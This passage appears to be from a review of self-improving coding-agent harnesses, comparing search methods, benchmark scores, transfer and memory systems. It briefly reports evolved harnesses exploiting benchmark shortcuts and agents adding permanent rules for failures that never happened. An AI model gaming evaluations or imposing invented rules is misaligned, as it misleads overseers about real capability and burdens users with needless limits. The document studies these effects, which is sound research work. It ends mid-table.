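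The correlation determines how often the guide value picks the better of two versions. If scores and targets follow a normal distribution, the version with the higher guide value has the stronger best descendant with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This probability is 65% for SICA (r = 0.444), 59% for DGM (r = 0.285) and 78% for HGM (r = 0.778), compared with 50% for a random choice.

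So a version's own score helps only a little in choosing a parent. This is a problem for greedy selection, which always edits the top scorer, and also for DGM, which relies mainly on the same score but spreads its choices over more versions.

On SWE-Verified-60, SICA's correlation was higher than DGM's, so the study gives no reason to prefer DGM's rule there. On Polyglot, DGM's correlation was higher. The guide is the same quantity in both systems, so these differences must come from the particular trees or from chance. DGM's actual rule also depends on how many working children a version has, which the correlation leaves out.

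SICA's correlation of 0.444 on SWE-Verified-60 is too uncertain to be of much use. At most five of the six versions in its tree have descendants, and with five data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95.

HGM's advantage is probably real but overstated. HGM gives more edits and tests to families with high pooled scores, and a larger family has more chances to produce one very high score. This would raise the correlation even if the pooled score had no predictive value. The pooled score also depends on results from descendants, so until a new version has some, HGM has only that version's own results, like the other two systems. A fairer test would apply both guides to the same tree at the same moment, but Wang and colleagues measured each guide only on the tree its own system produced. HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-Verified-60 also shrinks from 0.334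 to 0.068 without the weighting.

### Greedy selection against HGM's rule in repeated runs

If pooled scores are a better guide, they should lead to better agents. Darzi and colleagues have their own method, which predicts the value of an edit before testing it. For comparison, they ran two other methods twelve times each. One used HGM's rule for choosing parents, and the other always edited the version with the highest score so far, which amounts to greedy selection. The table gives the average scores of these two methods on tasks that neither had used during its search.

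| Model and test | Starting agent | Greedy selection | HGM's rule | HGM's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The standard errors here are estimated from the published spread between runs, assuming the two methods' runs are independent. HGM's rule led in all four settings, by about two standard errors in both Polyglot settings. This is better evidence than the single runs in the original comparison.

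This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for choosing parents. All the methods had the same number of task evaluations, but the greedy method used most of its evaluations to test 96 practice edits. Darzi and colleagues' own method needs this step, but greedy selection makes little use of it. The practice edits left the greedy method only 24 edits in the search itself, compared with 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+ for HGM's rule. On Polyglot, with a sixth of the edits, greedy selection achieved nearly half of HGM's gain with Sonnet 4.5 and about a quarter with GPT-4o.

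The greedy edits also showed little sign of building on each other. On Polyglot, the best of the 96 practice edits scored 60.6% with Sonnet 4.5 and 24.2% with GPT-4o, slightly higher than the agents produced by 24 greedy steps.

A comparison outside coding found a smaller difference between following one line and keeping many versions. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) tests ways of improving a repository of software interfaces for an agent that works on OSWorld V2, a benchmark of computer tasks. In linear evolution, an editing agent kept refining the newest version, while population-based evolution kept several versions. Both fully solved 19.44% of tasks. With partial credit, the population scored 51.06% and the single line 47.17%. When the editing agent had no virtual machine for trying out its changes, the population's partial-credit score fell to 46.90%, but its share of fully solved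 tasks rose to 21.30%. Access to the virtual machine therefore affected both scores at least as much as the number of versions kept.

### Live-SWE-agent's 65.0%

Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of SWE-Verified-60, or 39 tasks, five more than HGM. Their table lists GPT-5 mini as the model for all four systems, and all four did use it to solve the tasks. However, SICA, DGM and HGM used GPT-5 to write their edits, whereas Live-SWE-agent used only GPT-5 mini to write its tools.

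Xia and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from Wang and colleagues instead of rerunning the systems. The copied scores include SICA's 50.0%, which came from the run that broke down. They are for agents descended from DGM's starting agent, which solved 40% of the tasks. Live-SWE-agent is mini-SWE-agent with extra instructions, but the comparison has no score for mini-SWE-agent alone on these 60 tasks.

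That missing score would have been cheap to obtain. A blog post by the SWE-bench team (2025) put the price of running mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini on the full benchmark at $18. At that rate, 60 tasks would cost about $2.

Results on the full benchmark allow a rough estimate of plain mini-SWE-agent's score on the 60 tasks. With GPT-5 mini, it solves 59.8% of all 500 tasks, and the 60 tasks don't seem unusually hard for this harness, since Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% on them and 63.0% on all 500. If the plain agent also solved about 60% of the subset, it would solve 36 tasks, 12 more than DGM's starting agent and two more than HGM's final agent. Tool writing would then account for only three of the 15 tasks that separate Live-SWE-agent from the agent that the other systems started with.

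HGM had two advantages. It used GPT-5 as its editor, and Wang and colleagues chose its final agent by results on the same 60 tasks, which tends to inflate the score. Xia and colleagues did not select among versions this way. Their agent also needs no search before use, while Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments. Live-SWE-agent is therefore clearly a cheaper way to get a good score on these tasks with GPT-5 mini, but the 65.0% score is much weaker evidence that editing during a task improves an agent more than editing between rounds.

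On all 500 tasks, again with GPT-5 mini, both studies report scores before and after self-editing, which makes the role of the starting harness easier to see. Live-SWE-agent rose from 59.8% to 63.0% and HGM from 53.2% to 61.4%, so Live-SWE-agent's lead shrank from 33 tasks to eight. HGM's gain was more than twice as large, although it had more room to improve. The final difference of 1.6 points is about half a standard error, so neither agent is clearly better.

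Both systems started here with a command shell as their only tool, so the 33-task difference comes from less visible parts of the harness, such as the prompt, the control loop and the limits on time and steps. HGM's two starting agents differ even more. The one for the 60-task contest had a file editor but only a one-hour limit, and it solved 40% of its tasks. The shell-only agent had five hours and solved 53.2%. The task sets differ, so the harness can't account for all of the 13-point gap. But Wang and colleagues extended the limit because they worried that a short one would eliminate strong agents too early, and the one-hour limit may have held back all three systems in the contest.

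A direct test would start HGM from mini-SWE-agent, or add the tool-writing instructions to DGM's starting agent. Neither study did this.

### Who ran the contests

In both of these comparisons on SWE-Verified-60, the winning system's developers also ran or assembled the comparison. The same is true of the comparison in which Liu and colleagues found their Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) ahead of HGM. Ren and colleagues likewise ran the comparison of ELITE with DGM and HGM.

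This can happen without unfairness. Researchers know their own system best and quickly notice when something is wrong with it, but they can easily mistake a bug in a rival system for a weakness of its method. If Robeyns and colleagues had run the HGM comparison, they would presumably have fixed SICA's context overflow and restarted the run.

HGM's results depended heavily on the setting. The system gained ten tasks in its developers' comparison and three in the comparison with MGM. The second comparison allowed only 200 task evaluations and started with a much stronger combination of model and harness. That combination solved 41 of the 60 tasks before any editing, more than the final agents of SICA, DGM, HGM or Live-SWE-agent solved with GPT-5 mini. Changing the model and starting point can therefore affect the number of tasks solved more than any difference between methods in the original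 comparison.

Repeated runs would help, but they take a lot of computing time. HGM and MGM each took about four days on eight H100 processors to edit and test their agents on SWE-Verified-60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the number of independent runs.

Repeating the comparison with the strongest current models would not help, because the tasks are too easy for them. Vals AI lists three models at 96% or more with plain mini-SWE-agent. At that rate, an unedited agent would fail only about two of the 60 tasks, the same as the gap between SICA and DGM.

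## ELITE, a single lineage that tries several edits per round

ELITE, which Ren and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps only one version of the agent but tries seven different edits before each step. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, it scored within two tasks of both DGM and HGM, which keep archives. The comparison tests the common view, shared by the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), that single-lineage systems often get stuck and that an archive is the solution.

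### One round, step by step

ELITE is short for Explore-then-Integrate. At the start of each round, the model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements together. For each one, it must name a limitation in the code, a mechanism that would remove it, and the conditions for counting the work as finished.

The agent implements each proposal in a separate copy of the current version, with a limit of 30 minutes. Scripts then check whether the code compiles, whether the tools load and whether the edit changed only permitted files. Children that fail these checks are eliminated.

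Next, the agent returns to the unedited parent and writes one combined version. It reads a summary of every surviving child, picks one to three, studies their full code changes and rewrites the compatible parts as a single edit. The combined version goes through stricter checks, including short scripted runs that test whether each tool call gets its matching result and whether the agent stops when it should. If it passes, it replaces the parent, even if it is worse at fixing bugs. Otherwise, the parent stays for another round.

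In the sixth round of one run, two children had each improved the shell tool. The first child made the tool report a command's exit code, so that the agent could notice a silent failure, but the tool still timed out on very long output. The second child's version could return long output but gave no exit code. A tool combining both edits returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct exit code. A system that picks one child per round would have kept only one of these improvements.

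Ren and colleagues scored the intermediate versions only after the search, so ELITE never saw the results.

### The contest with DGM and HGM

All three systems started from DGM's basic initial agent. In each contest, one model both wrote the edits and solved the tasks. DGM and HGM used results on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches.

| System | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hours | Cost | Task evaluations | Score, Qwen-3.7-Plus | Hours | Cost | Task evaluations |
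|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | – | – | – | 33.3% | – | – | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 4.9 | $8 | 0 | 45.6% | 7.4 | $20 | 0 |
| DGM | 86.7% | 43.2 | $45 | 810 | 50.0% | 48.3 | $125 | 820 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 15.7 | $30 | 800 | 48.3% | 19.7 | $90 | 800 |

The DeepSeek scores are averages of three runs. ELITE's runs solved 52, 51 and 51 tasks, DGM's 52, 51 and 53, and HGM's 52, 53 and 54. HGM may have a small real advantage, but DGM's average lead over ELITE is less than one task. DGM and HGM also chose their agents by results on these same 60 tasks, which favors them.

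ELITE achieved about three quarters of DGM's gain with Qwen and nearly all of it with DeepSeek. It trailed DGM by 1.1 points with DeepSeek and 4.4 with Qwen, and trailed HGM by 2.7 points with both. DGM and HGM each had only one Qwen run, so a difference of two or three tasks may be luck.

Five of the eight researchers behind ELITE had also worked on HGM, so they are less likely to have set it up carelessly for the comparison. The running times are harder to compare, because DGM wrote one edit at a time while ELITE wrote up to seven in parallel. The cost savings are clearer, because ELITE spent nothing on scoring.

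The contest does not show where any of the systems would have stopped improving. Judging by the reported hourly rates, DGM attempted about 25 edits with DeepSeek, compared with 80 in its original SWE-bench run. HGM attempted about 59 and ELITE about 80. ELITE tried about three times as many edits as DGM at less than a fifth of the cost.

### One large step, then small ones

Ren and colleagues traced one of the DeepSeek runs. ELITE accepted its first update in round 2, which raised the score from 60.0% (36 tasks) to 81.7% (49 tasks). Four more updates, in rounds 4, 5, 6 and 9, added a net three tasks, and two of them lowered the score. The first update produced about four fifths of the total gain.

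The other five rounds left the agent unchanged. In three, the model failed to produce a usable set of proposals, and in two, the combined version failed the final checks. The flat stretches of the curve therefore come from failed rounds and do not show that useful edits had run out.

Merging contributed little to the gain from the first update, because six of the seven edits would each have produced most of it alone. When Ren and colleagues scored the seven children separately, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, and one solved 3.3%. The merged version solved 81.7%, slightly less than the best child.

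Surprisingly, six different edits each gained 10 to 14 tasks. Several may have removed the same obstacle, or the starting agent may have had an unlucky evaluation. Either way, the edits were far better than those in DGM's original run. Even with the broken child included, they raised the score by about 9 points on average, compared with the 1.1 points He found in DGM's logs. He also estimates that an average above about half a point would be hard to reconcile with the flat curve of DGM's latest-only variant. When most edits help this much, a lineage can improve even if nobody knows which ones worked.

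That advantage had mostly gone after the first step. The next four updates added an average of 1.25 points each, less than one task.

Merging may still have helped later. On ten randomly chosen tasks, the combined version scored higher than the average of its children at all five updates, with an overall score of 68% against their 48%. But this comparison is lenient, because the average includes weak children that a system with benchmark scores could avoid. The sample was too small to compare the combined version with the best child.

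Progress was slower in a run that started from a better harness. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 and accepted six updates in ten rounds. The score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The agent solved one more task after the first update and six more over the next five. This suggests that the large first jump in the DeepSeek run came from the weak starting agent, but the two runs also used different models, and this was a single run.

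The starting score in that run also looks low. The unedited agent, plain mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, failed 15 of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the same agent with the older Opus 5 had failed only 15 of all 500. Some part of the setup, perhaps a limit on time or output, probably held Opus 5.5 back, and ELITE may have gained partly by working around it.

Editing without test results does not always help. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised its harness over five rounds on Terminal-Bench, using records of its own attempts without being told whether they had succeeded. The average score across three models fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. Sampling five solutions per task with the original harness and letting the model choose one raised the average to 72.3%. This test differs from ELITE's in several ways, including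 its use of attempts at the tasks, but it shows that an agent's own judgment can be a poor guide to improving its harness.

### Transfer, and whether task feedback causes overfitting

Ren and colleagues tested the final agents on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 50 Polyglot tasks that none of the searches had used. With DeepSeek, ELITE gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, while HGM gained 1.3 and DGM lost 0.7. ELITE's three runs scored 72% to 74%, and the other systems' six runs scored 62% to 68%. ELITE's lead is larger than the variation between runs, but all 50 SWE-bench tasks come from Django and Sphinx. On Polyglot, ELITE gained 5.3 points and HGM 0.7, while DGM lost 1.3.

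The researchers suggest that reusing the same benchmark tasks may encourage edits that help only on that benchmark. ELITE avoids this because it never sees the results. If that explained its better transfer, versions of ELITE without task feedback should generally transfer well and versions with it badly. Their ablations provide a rough test. The table shows changes from the starting agent in percentage points, all with DeepSeek.

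| System or variant | Uses task results | Runs | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | no | 3 | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| DGM | yes | 3 | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| HGM | yes | 3 | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| One edit per round | no | 1 | +21.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven proposals written as one edit | no | 1 | +18.3 | +8.0 | +2.0 |
| Model picks one of seven children | no | 1 | +23.3 | +4.0 | 0 |
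| Pairwise judge picks one of seven | no | 1 | +25.0 | +8.0 | −18.0 |
| Best-scoring of seven children | yes | 1 | +31.7 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| No structured proposals | no | 1 | +25.0 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| No checks | no | 3 | −0.6 | −12.7 | −18.7 |

The variant with one edit per round is the clearest evidence against the overfitting explanation. It received no task results, yet it gained 13 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and none on the other two benchmarks, so an uneven gain can arise without feedback. This may be because the starting agent had faults that mattered more in SWE-bench Pro's large repositories than in the other tasks.

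The results for the variants that picked one child support the same conclusion. Choosing by benchmark score raised performance by 6 points on one transfer benchmark and lowered it by 2 on the other. Letting the model choose without scores raised the first by 4 points and left the second unchanged. With 50 tasks per benchmark, the two variants differed by only one task on each. With Qwen, HGM also transferred nearly as well as ELITE. HGM gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot, while ELITE gained 8.7 and 11.3.

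Full ELITE transferred best, and the variant that wrote all seven proposals as one edit came second on average. Both put several improvements into each new version, which may give the agent broader abilities. But the variant without structured proposals also merged edits from seven children, and it had no average gain on the transfer benchmarks. The table mostly reports single runs, so it can cast doubt on one explanation for the transfer results but can't establish another.

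Other studies show that overfitting to task results occurs but varies by benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for shortcuts in evolved harnesses, removed them and measured how far the scores fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a particular kind of answer was correct for 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, and all three systems tested learned to choose it. Across 21 settings with clear gains, such shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the improvement.

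On SWE-bench Verified, they found no shortcuts in four of the five settings with clear gains. Yet in two of those four, the evolved harness did worse than the starting harness on tasks held back from the search. Their method can miss subtle shortcuts, but this is further evidence that a harness can transfer poorly without using an obvious one.

Improvements made using task feedback can still transfer to other tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, improved an agent on legal tasks and then tested it on three other workplace benchmarks. Unrestricted editing raised the legal score by 3.4 points but raised the average on the other benchmarks by only 0.6. They then limited the number of edits per round, screened out edits specific to the benchmark, and required larger gains to justify higher costs. With these rules, the legal score rose by 1.1 points and the average on the other benchmarks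 rose by 3.9. Both versions used task results, so the difference came from how the system used them.

### Several edits per round in place of an archive

ELITE is the most direct evidence that trying several edits per round can substitute for an archive. In each round, it tested seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and continued from the one that scored best. It kept no archive and never returned to an older version. Its final agent solved 55 of the 60 tasks (91.7%), compared with averages of 52 for DGM and 53 for HGM.

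However, this was only one run, and it finished just one task ahead of HGM's best. It also had a much larger evaluation budget. Testing seven children on 30 tasks takes 210 task evaluations per round, or up to 2,100 over ten rounds, compared with about 800 for each archive-based system. With the same budget, DGM or HGM might have caught up.

ELITE's own results also improved as it tried more edits per round. The figures for three to nine edits are averages of three runs, and the first row comes from a single run.

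| Edits per round | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 70.7% | 68.7% |
| 7 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% |

With nine edits per round, ELITE matched HGM on SWE-bench Pro without scoring any version during the search. On the other two benchmarks, using more than seven edits per round brought no further gain.

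Over ten rounds, the single-edit version could try only ten edits, while full ELITE could try 70 and then write ten combined ones. Ren and colleagues did not run the single-edit version for 70 or 80 rounds, so full ELITE's advantage could come from making more edits in total rather than from trying several on the same parent. The single-edit version finished at 81.7%, the score that the traced run of full ELITE had reached after its first update.

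ELITE does not select for better coding, but it still needs the mechanical checks to reject broken versions. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro finished at 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent, and the other two scores fell much further.

The final checks probably matter more than the early ones. In the traced run, the early checks rejected seven children, but six of those rejections were false alarms. The final checks rejected two combined versions, one because it handled tool calls in the wrong order and the other because it exceeded a limit on calls.

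A single lineage can also go wrong by relying on the pairwise judge alone. Fu and colleagues combine such a judge with benchmark scores and an archive in SIFT, so a bad choice there affects only one branch. When the judge alone chose each successor in ELITE, the agent's score fell 18 points on Polyglot, although it rose 25 on SWE-bench Pro. The Polyglot drop amounts to nine tasks in one run, so an unlucky edit may be responsible, but the lineage had no earlier version to return to.

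*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single lineage, and tests several small edits in each round on two sets of tasks. It keeps an edit only if it improves the score on one set without lowering it on the other, then merges the edits that pass. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 52.0% to 55.5% with GLM-5, from 46.0% to 52.5% with MiniMax M2.5, and from 19.5% to 41.5% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. All three models also improved on the 33 of those tasks whose records the agent never saw, but scores on these 33 helped decide which edits were kept, so they were not a fully independent test.

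Neither study added an archive to a system that already merges several edits per round. Ren and colleagues propose adding one to ELITE as the next step, so that the search could return to earlier versions after an update lowers the score. Two updates lowered the score in their traced run, but it still ended at its highest score.

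## Agents that keep their edits from one task to the next

SICA edits its code only after attempting a whole set of benchmark tasks, and Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of every task. An agent could instead work through a stream of tasks and keep what it writes along the way. Xia and colleagues suggest this for Live-SWE-agent, which would then no longer need to write a new file editor for every bug. But the agent would also keep any faulty tools, which could spoil many later tasks before anyone noticed.

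When an agent works through a stream of tasks, researchers can plot its score against the number of tasks it has seen. This is the most direct way to check whether the gains from self-editing level off. But if an agent solves 60% of its first 100 tasks and 65% of tasks 401 to 500, it may have improved, or the later tasks may have been easier. To tell which, researchers can retest the agent on the same fixed tasks at intervals, or run a second agent on the same stream and discard its edits after each task.

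### What the agents keep

*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent notes on earlier attempts to fix bugs, both successful and failed. Each note contains the earlier attempt's interpretation of the issue and general advice about the code change. For a new issue, SWE-Exp finds the ten most similar past issues, and a model picks one and adapts its note to the new problem. In one Django issue, for example, converting a member of an enumeration to text gave the wrong string. Without notes, the agent patched the code that prepares values for the database, which did not solve the problem, but with a note it corrected the enumeration's own conversion method.

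These notes contain more than the agent could have learned from its own attempts. Some of the published examples refer to the reference fix, so the model that wrote them could see the correct solution to the past issue. An agent working on a real bug would have that solution only after someone had fixed the bug.

MemCoder, which Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory*, learns from the past commits of a project's human developers. For each commit, a model writes keywords, a description of the problem, an analysis of its cause and a summary of the solution. The agent searches these records while it works, but can see only those older than the issue it is working on. A sub-agent also uses them to write tests and a checklist. MemCoder is also designed to save the agent's own solutions once a person has approved them, but the experiments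 do not measure the effect of doing so.

HarnessFix keeps the changes it makes to the harness itself. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it traces each failed attempt to the step that caused the failure, and then to the responsible code or prompt. In one example, an agent sent a payment request without the recipient's email address. The call failed, but the harness treated it as a success and let the agent finish. The planned repair was to show the agent the error and to accept the task as complete only if the payment request existed. HarnessFix works in batches, not after every task. The paper used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to collect failures, 50 more to check the repairs, and another 100 for the final test.

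All three systems use frozen models. The HarnessFix scores below are averages of three runs.

| System | Model | Test tasks | Without kept material | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Exp | DeepSeek-V3 | 500 | 37.8% | 42.0% | +4.2 |
| SWE-Exp | Claude 4 Sonnet | 500 | 70.8% | 73.0% | +2.2 |
| MemCoder | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 500 | 68.4% | 77.8% | +9.4 |
| HarnessFix | GPT-5 mini | 100 | 45.3% | 57.3% | +12.0 |
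| HarnessFix | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61.3% | 71.7% | +10.4 |

MemCoder's gain of 47 tasks is well beyond noise, and most of it came from the memory. Searching raw commits raised the score from 68.4% to 73.0%, and adding explanations raised it to 76.4%. The sub-agent added the last 1.4 points. The memory held only human work, so the gain is evidence that project history helps an agent, but it doesn't show whether an agent can improve by keeping its own edits.

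SWE-Exp's gains are smaller and less certain. The paper gives the DeepSeek score without notes as 37.8% in one place and 37.2% in another. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the 70.8% baseline is the score of SWE-Search, which SWE-Exp extends. SWE-Exp also splits the work between a planning agent and an acting agent, so the notes may not account for all of the 2.2-point gain.

HarnessFix shows the largest gains, but its starting scores look low. It started from mini-SWE-agent, which solves 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini and 70.6% with Sonnet 4.5. The starting score with GPT-5 mini was 14.5 points below the full-benchmark figure. That is about three standard errors for a random draw of 100 tasks, so a hard sample probably does not explain the whole gap. After the repairs, both models scored within three points of the unedited agent's usual result. As with SICA, much of the improvement may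 have come from fixing problems that had lowered the starting score.

Some of the repairs also seem to work best for the model they were made for. On GAIA, a set of research questions, four models gained 14.5 to 17.7 points when HarnessFix repaired the harness separately for each. The same four gained 5.5 to 9.5 points when they used the harness repaired for GPT-5 mini.

### Leveling off and falling back

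MemCoder and HarnessFix report only before-and-after scores, while SWE-Exp shows how the score changed as its bank of notes grew. Chen and colleagues added 100 notes at a time, in date order, and tested the agent with DeepSeek-V3 on the same 75 tasks from Django, SymPy and Sphinx each time. The score rose until the bank held about 300 notes, then moved up and down by one or two points.

Seventy-five tasks are too few to establish whether this apparent ceiling is real. Each task is worth 1.3 points, so the later changes in the score amount to about one task. If the notes helped on these tasks as much as they did on the full benchmark, the entire rise was only about three tasks. A slow improvement after 300 notes could easily have gone unnoticed.

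Even a real plateau would be easy to explain, because SWE-Exp gives the agent one note per issue, however many are stored. Once the bank contains a fairly close match for most issues, another 100 notes can improve the match only slightly. The notes also all came from runs of SWE-Search, which had no notes to use, so an agent improved by notes never wrote new ones. The curve therefore shows how the value of stored advice grows with its amount, but not the compounding gains that make self-editing attractive.

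SWE-Exp scored lower when the agent received more than one note at once: 42.0% with one note, 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. MemCoder could use more, perhaps because its records came from the project the agent was working on. When Deng and colleagues limited MemCoder to one search per task, its score on 200 tasks rose until the search returned about eight records, then flattened, and fell when the number became very large. Both groups suggest that irrelevant material distracts the model. An agent can therefore stop benefiting from its memory even though the memory still holds plenty of useful information.

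*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) reports a worse outcome. After each round of tasks, its agents turn their attempts into short written skills and add them to a pool that they use in every later round. When the agents kept every skill, their performance rose to a peak and then lost most of the gain. Bad skills misled the agents directly and also served as reference material for new skills, so their errors spread.

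That second route may explain why SWE-Exp's curve flattened rather than fell. Its notes did not influence one another, and a bad note could affect only the issues for which the system selected it. An agent that saves its own tools would be more vulnerable to errors, because it might use a faulty search tool while writing its next ten tools.

The frozen model can also limit an agent's performance, however much material the agent accumulates. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, harness edits improved scores on several text-based games but not on NetHack, which was too hard for the model.

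### When stored material does harm

Early versions of SWE-Exp let the planning agent cite notes in its instructions. The agent then kept following a note even after exploring the code had given it better information, and sometimes applied an unsuitable strategy. Chen and colleagues got better results by placing the note in the agent's context without requiring the agent to use it.

Choosing the right notes mattered about as much as having notes at all. When SWE-Exp picked notes by text similarity alone, its score fell to 38.2%, almost the same as with no notes. When it was given the original issue and its reference fix instead of notes, it scored 36.0%, slightly lower than with no notes. A correct fix for a different bug apparently helps little until someone has worked out the general lesson from it.

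Other attempts to give coding agents memory have done less well. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a system called CTIM-Rover added general and project-specific memories to an existing bug-fixing agent and failed to beat the original. Its developers suspected that the memories distracted the agent.

Results for written skills outside bug fixing are mixed too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, cites a benchmark on which agents with self-written skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents without any. Only one of the five configurations improved. The survey contrasts this with Voyager, a Minecraft agent that keeps a skill only after it has worked in the game.

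Libraries also tend to grow faster than their usefulness does. *SkillZip* (2026) found that the text of skills for function calling, mathematics and spreadsheet tasks grew to about five times its original length in five rounds. Each update might help with one case, but the rules began to repeat and overlap, and the agent had to read more text on every later task.

*Selm* (2026) illustrates what pruning can do. It started with five spreadsheet skills and scored 17.5% on the tasks it used to judge them. Adding five more skills left the score unchanged. In the next round, Selm added two skills and voted down four, and the score rose to 30.0%. Those percentages would fit a rise from 7 to 12 tasks out of 40, so luck may have played a part. Selm stops retrieving a skill once its confidence score falls to zero or below, and by the end it had retired three. The finished library scored 36.4%, compared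 with 30.0% for an agent with no skills.

### Catching a bad edit

HarnessFix has several defenses against bad edits. It looks for the same flaw across many tasks before changing anything, because a single failure may be an accident. It then chooses a type of repair from a fixed list, such as a limit on retries or a check on a tool's inputs, and specifies which files the repair may touch. Chen and colleagues drew up the list after studying 30 open-source agents. Finally, HarnessFix tests the patch on the 50 validation tasks and accepts it only if it reduces the target flaw without breaking too many tasks that the agent could already solve. It records rejected patches to avoid proposing them again.

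The researchers removed these parts one at a time, using GPT-5 mini.

| Version of HarnessFix | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 45.3% |
| Changes to prompts only | 48.3% |
| Free editing instead of listed repairs | 49.3% |
| No tracing of failures to their cause | 50.7% |
| No test before acceptance | 53.3% |
| Full system | 57.3% |

Without the acceptance test, HarnessFix still achieved two thirds of its gain. The test also helped on the three other benchmarks, by 2.0 to 6.1 points, so its benefit is probably real. Restricting the edits seems to have mattered more, since free editing achieved only a third of the gain. SICA and DGM both edit freely, which Chen and colleagues avoided because they expected it to produce unstable changes. However, the comparison covers only one system, and people who had already studied what tends to go wrong wrote its list of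 repairs, so it does not show how SICA would perform with the same restrictions.

Testing before acceptance made a larger difference in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Agents whose new skills were checked did slightly worse at first, because the checks also rejected some good skills. But these agents kept improving and finished above the unchecked agents' peak, with a smaller pool of skills. One check measures how skills perform together, because two skills that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination.

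*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that deleting harmful skills later may not restore all of the lost performance, because they have already influenced the skills written after them. The same can happen in a lineage of harnesses, but there the system can return to an earlier version. Undoing the damage as cleanly in a pool of skills requires a record of which skills influenced which others.

All these checks depend on reliable evidence about what went wrong, which is more available on benchmarks than in real work. HarnessFix relies on hidden tests to determine which validation tasks it solved, but an agent fixing new bugs may have only its own tests and judgment. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which agents in 15 of 60 runs added permanent rules to their harness in response to failures that had never happened.

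*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) measured how imperfect evidence affects three methods of maintaining skills, each tested with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With clean evidence, the methods gained 2.6 to 6.5 points on average over six benchmarks. When ordinary errors entered the learning process, only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain remained. These figures are averages over three complete runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this area, but the skills are written guidance, not edits to harness code.

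### The order of the tasks

An agent that keeps its edits may end up with different ones depending on which tasks come first. If it starts with 50 Django bugs, it may fill its library with tools that suit Django and then use them in other projects. HarnessFix largely avoids this problem by collecting failures from all its training tasks before making repairs.

SWE-Exp added notes in a single order, by date, to produce its curve. This order is realistic, since a working agent also meets bugs in the order people report them, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of notes from the effect of their content. If the third batch of 100 happened to include many issues like the test tasks, the score would have risen there and flattened afterward, even if the total number of notes made no difference.

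The remedy is to run the same tasks in several shuffled orders. Researchers would also need to repeat runs in the same order, because *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* found that agents with accumulated memory often vary more between runs than agents without it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* cites FinEvo-Bench, which pairs an agent that keeps its updates with one that does not and gives them independently shuffled streams of tasks. The survey also recommends retesting agents on old tasks to see whether they have lost abilities while gaining new ones.

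A similar test on SWE-bench Verified need not be expensive. With DeepSeek-V3, SWE-Exp cost about $0.13 per task and SWE-Search $0.12. Running both on all 500 tasks in five different orders would cost around $625, plus the cost of writing the notes.

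## Telling a ceiling from noise in the published curves

The curves for SICA, DGM, HGM and ELITE, like SWE-Exp's, come mostly from small sets of tasks, so a stretch that looks flat may actually rise slightly. Saying that a system reaches its ceiling "sooner" is also ambiguous, because it can mean in fewer rounds, with fewer task evaluations, for less money, or at a lower score.

A lower score is always a disadvantage, but an early plateau may not be. Suppose one system climbs to 50% in ten rounds and stays there, while another needs 80 rounds to reach 50%. The first is the better choice, and its early plateau matters only if the second goes on to score higher.

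### Sooner by which measure?

Several counts in this table are estimates from published prices, testing rules and hourly rates.

| System and tasks | Start | End | Rounds or edits | Task evaluations | Cost | 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
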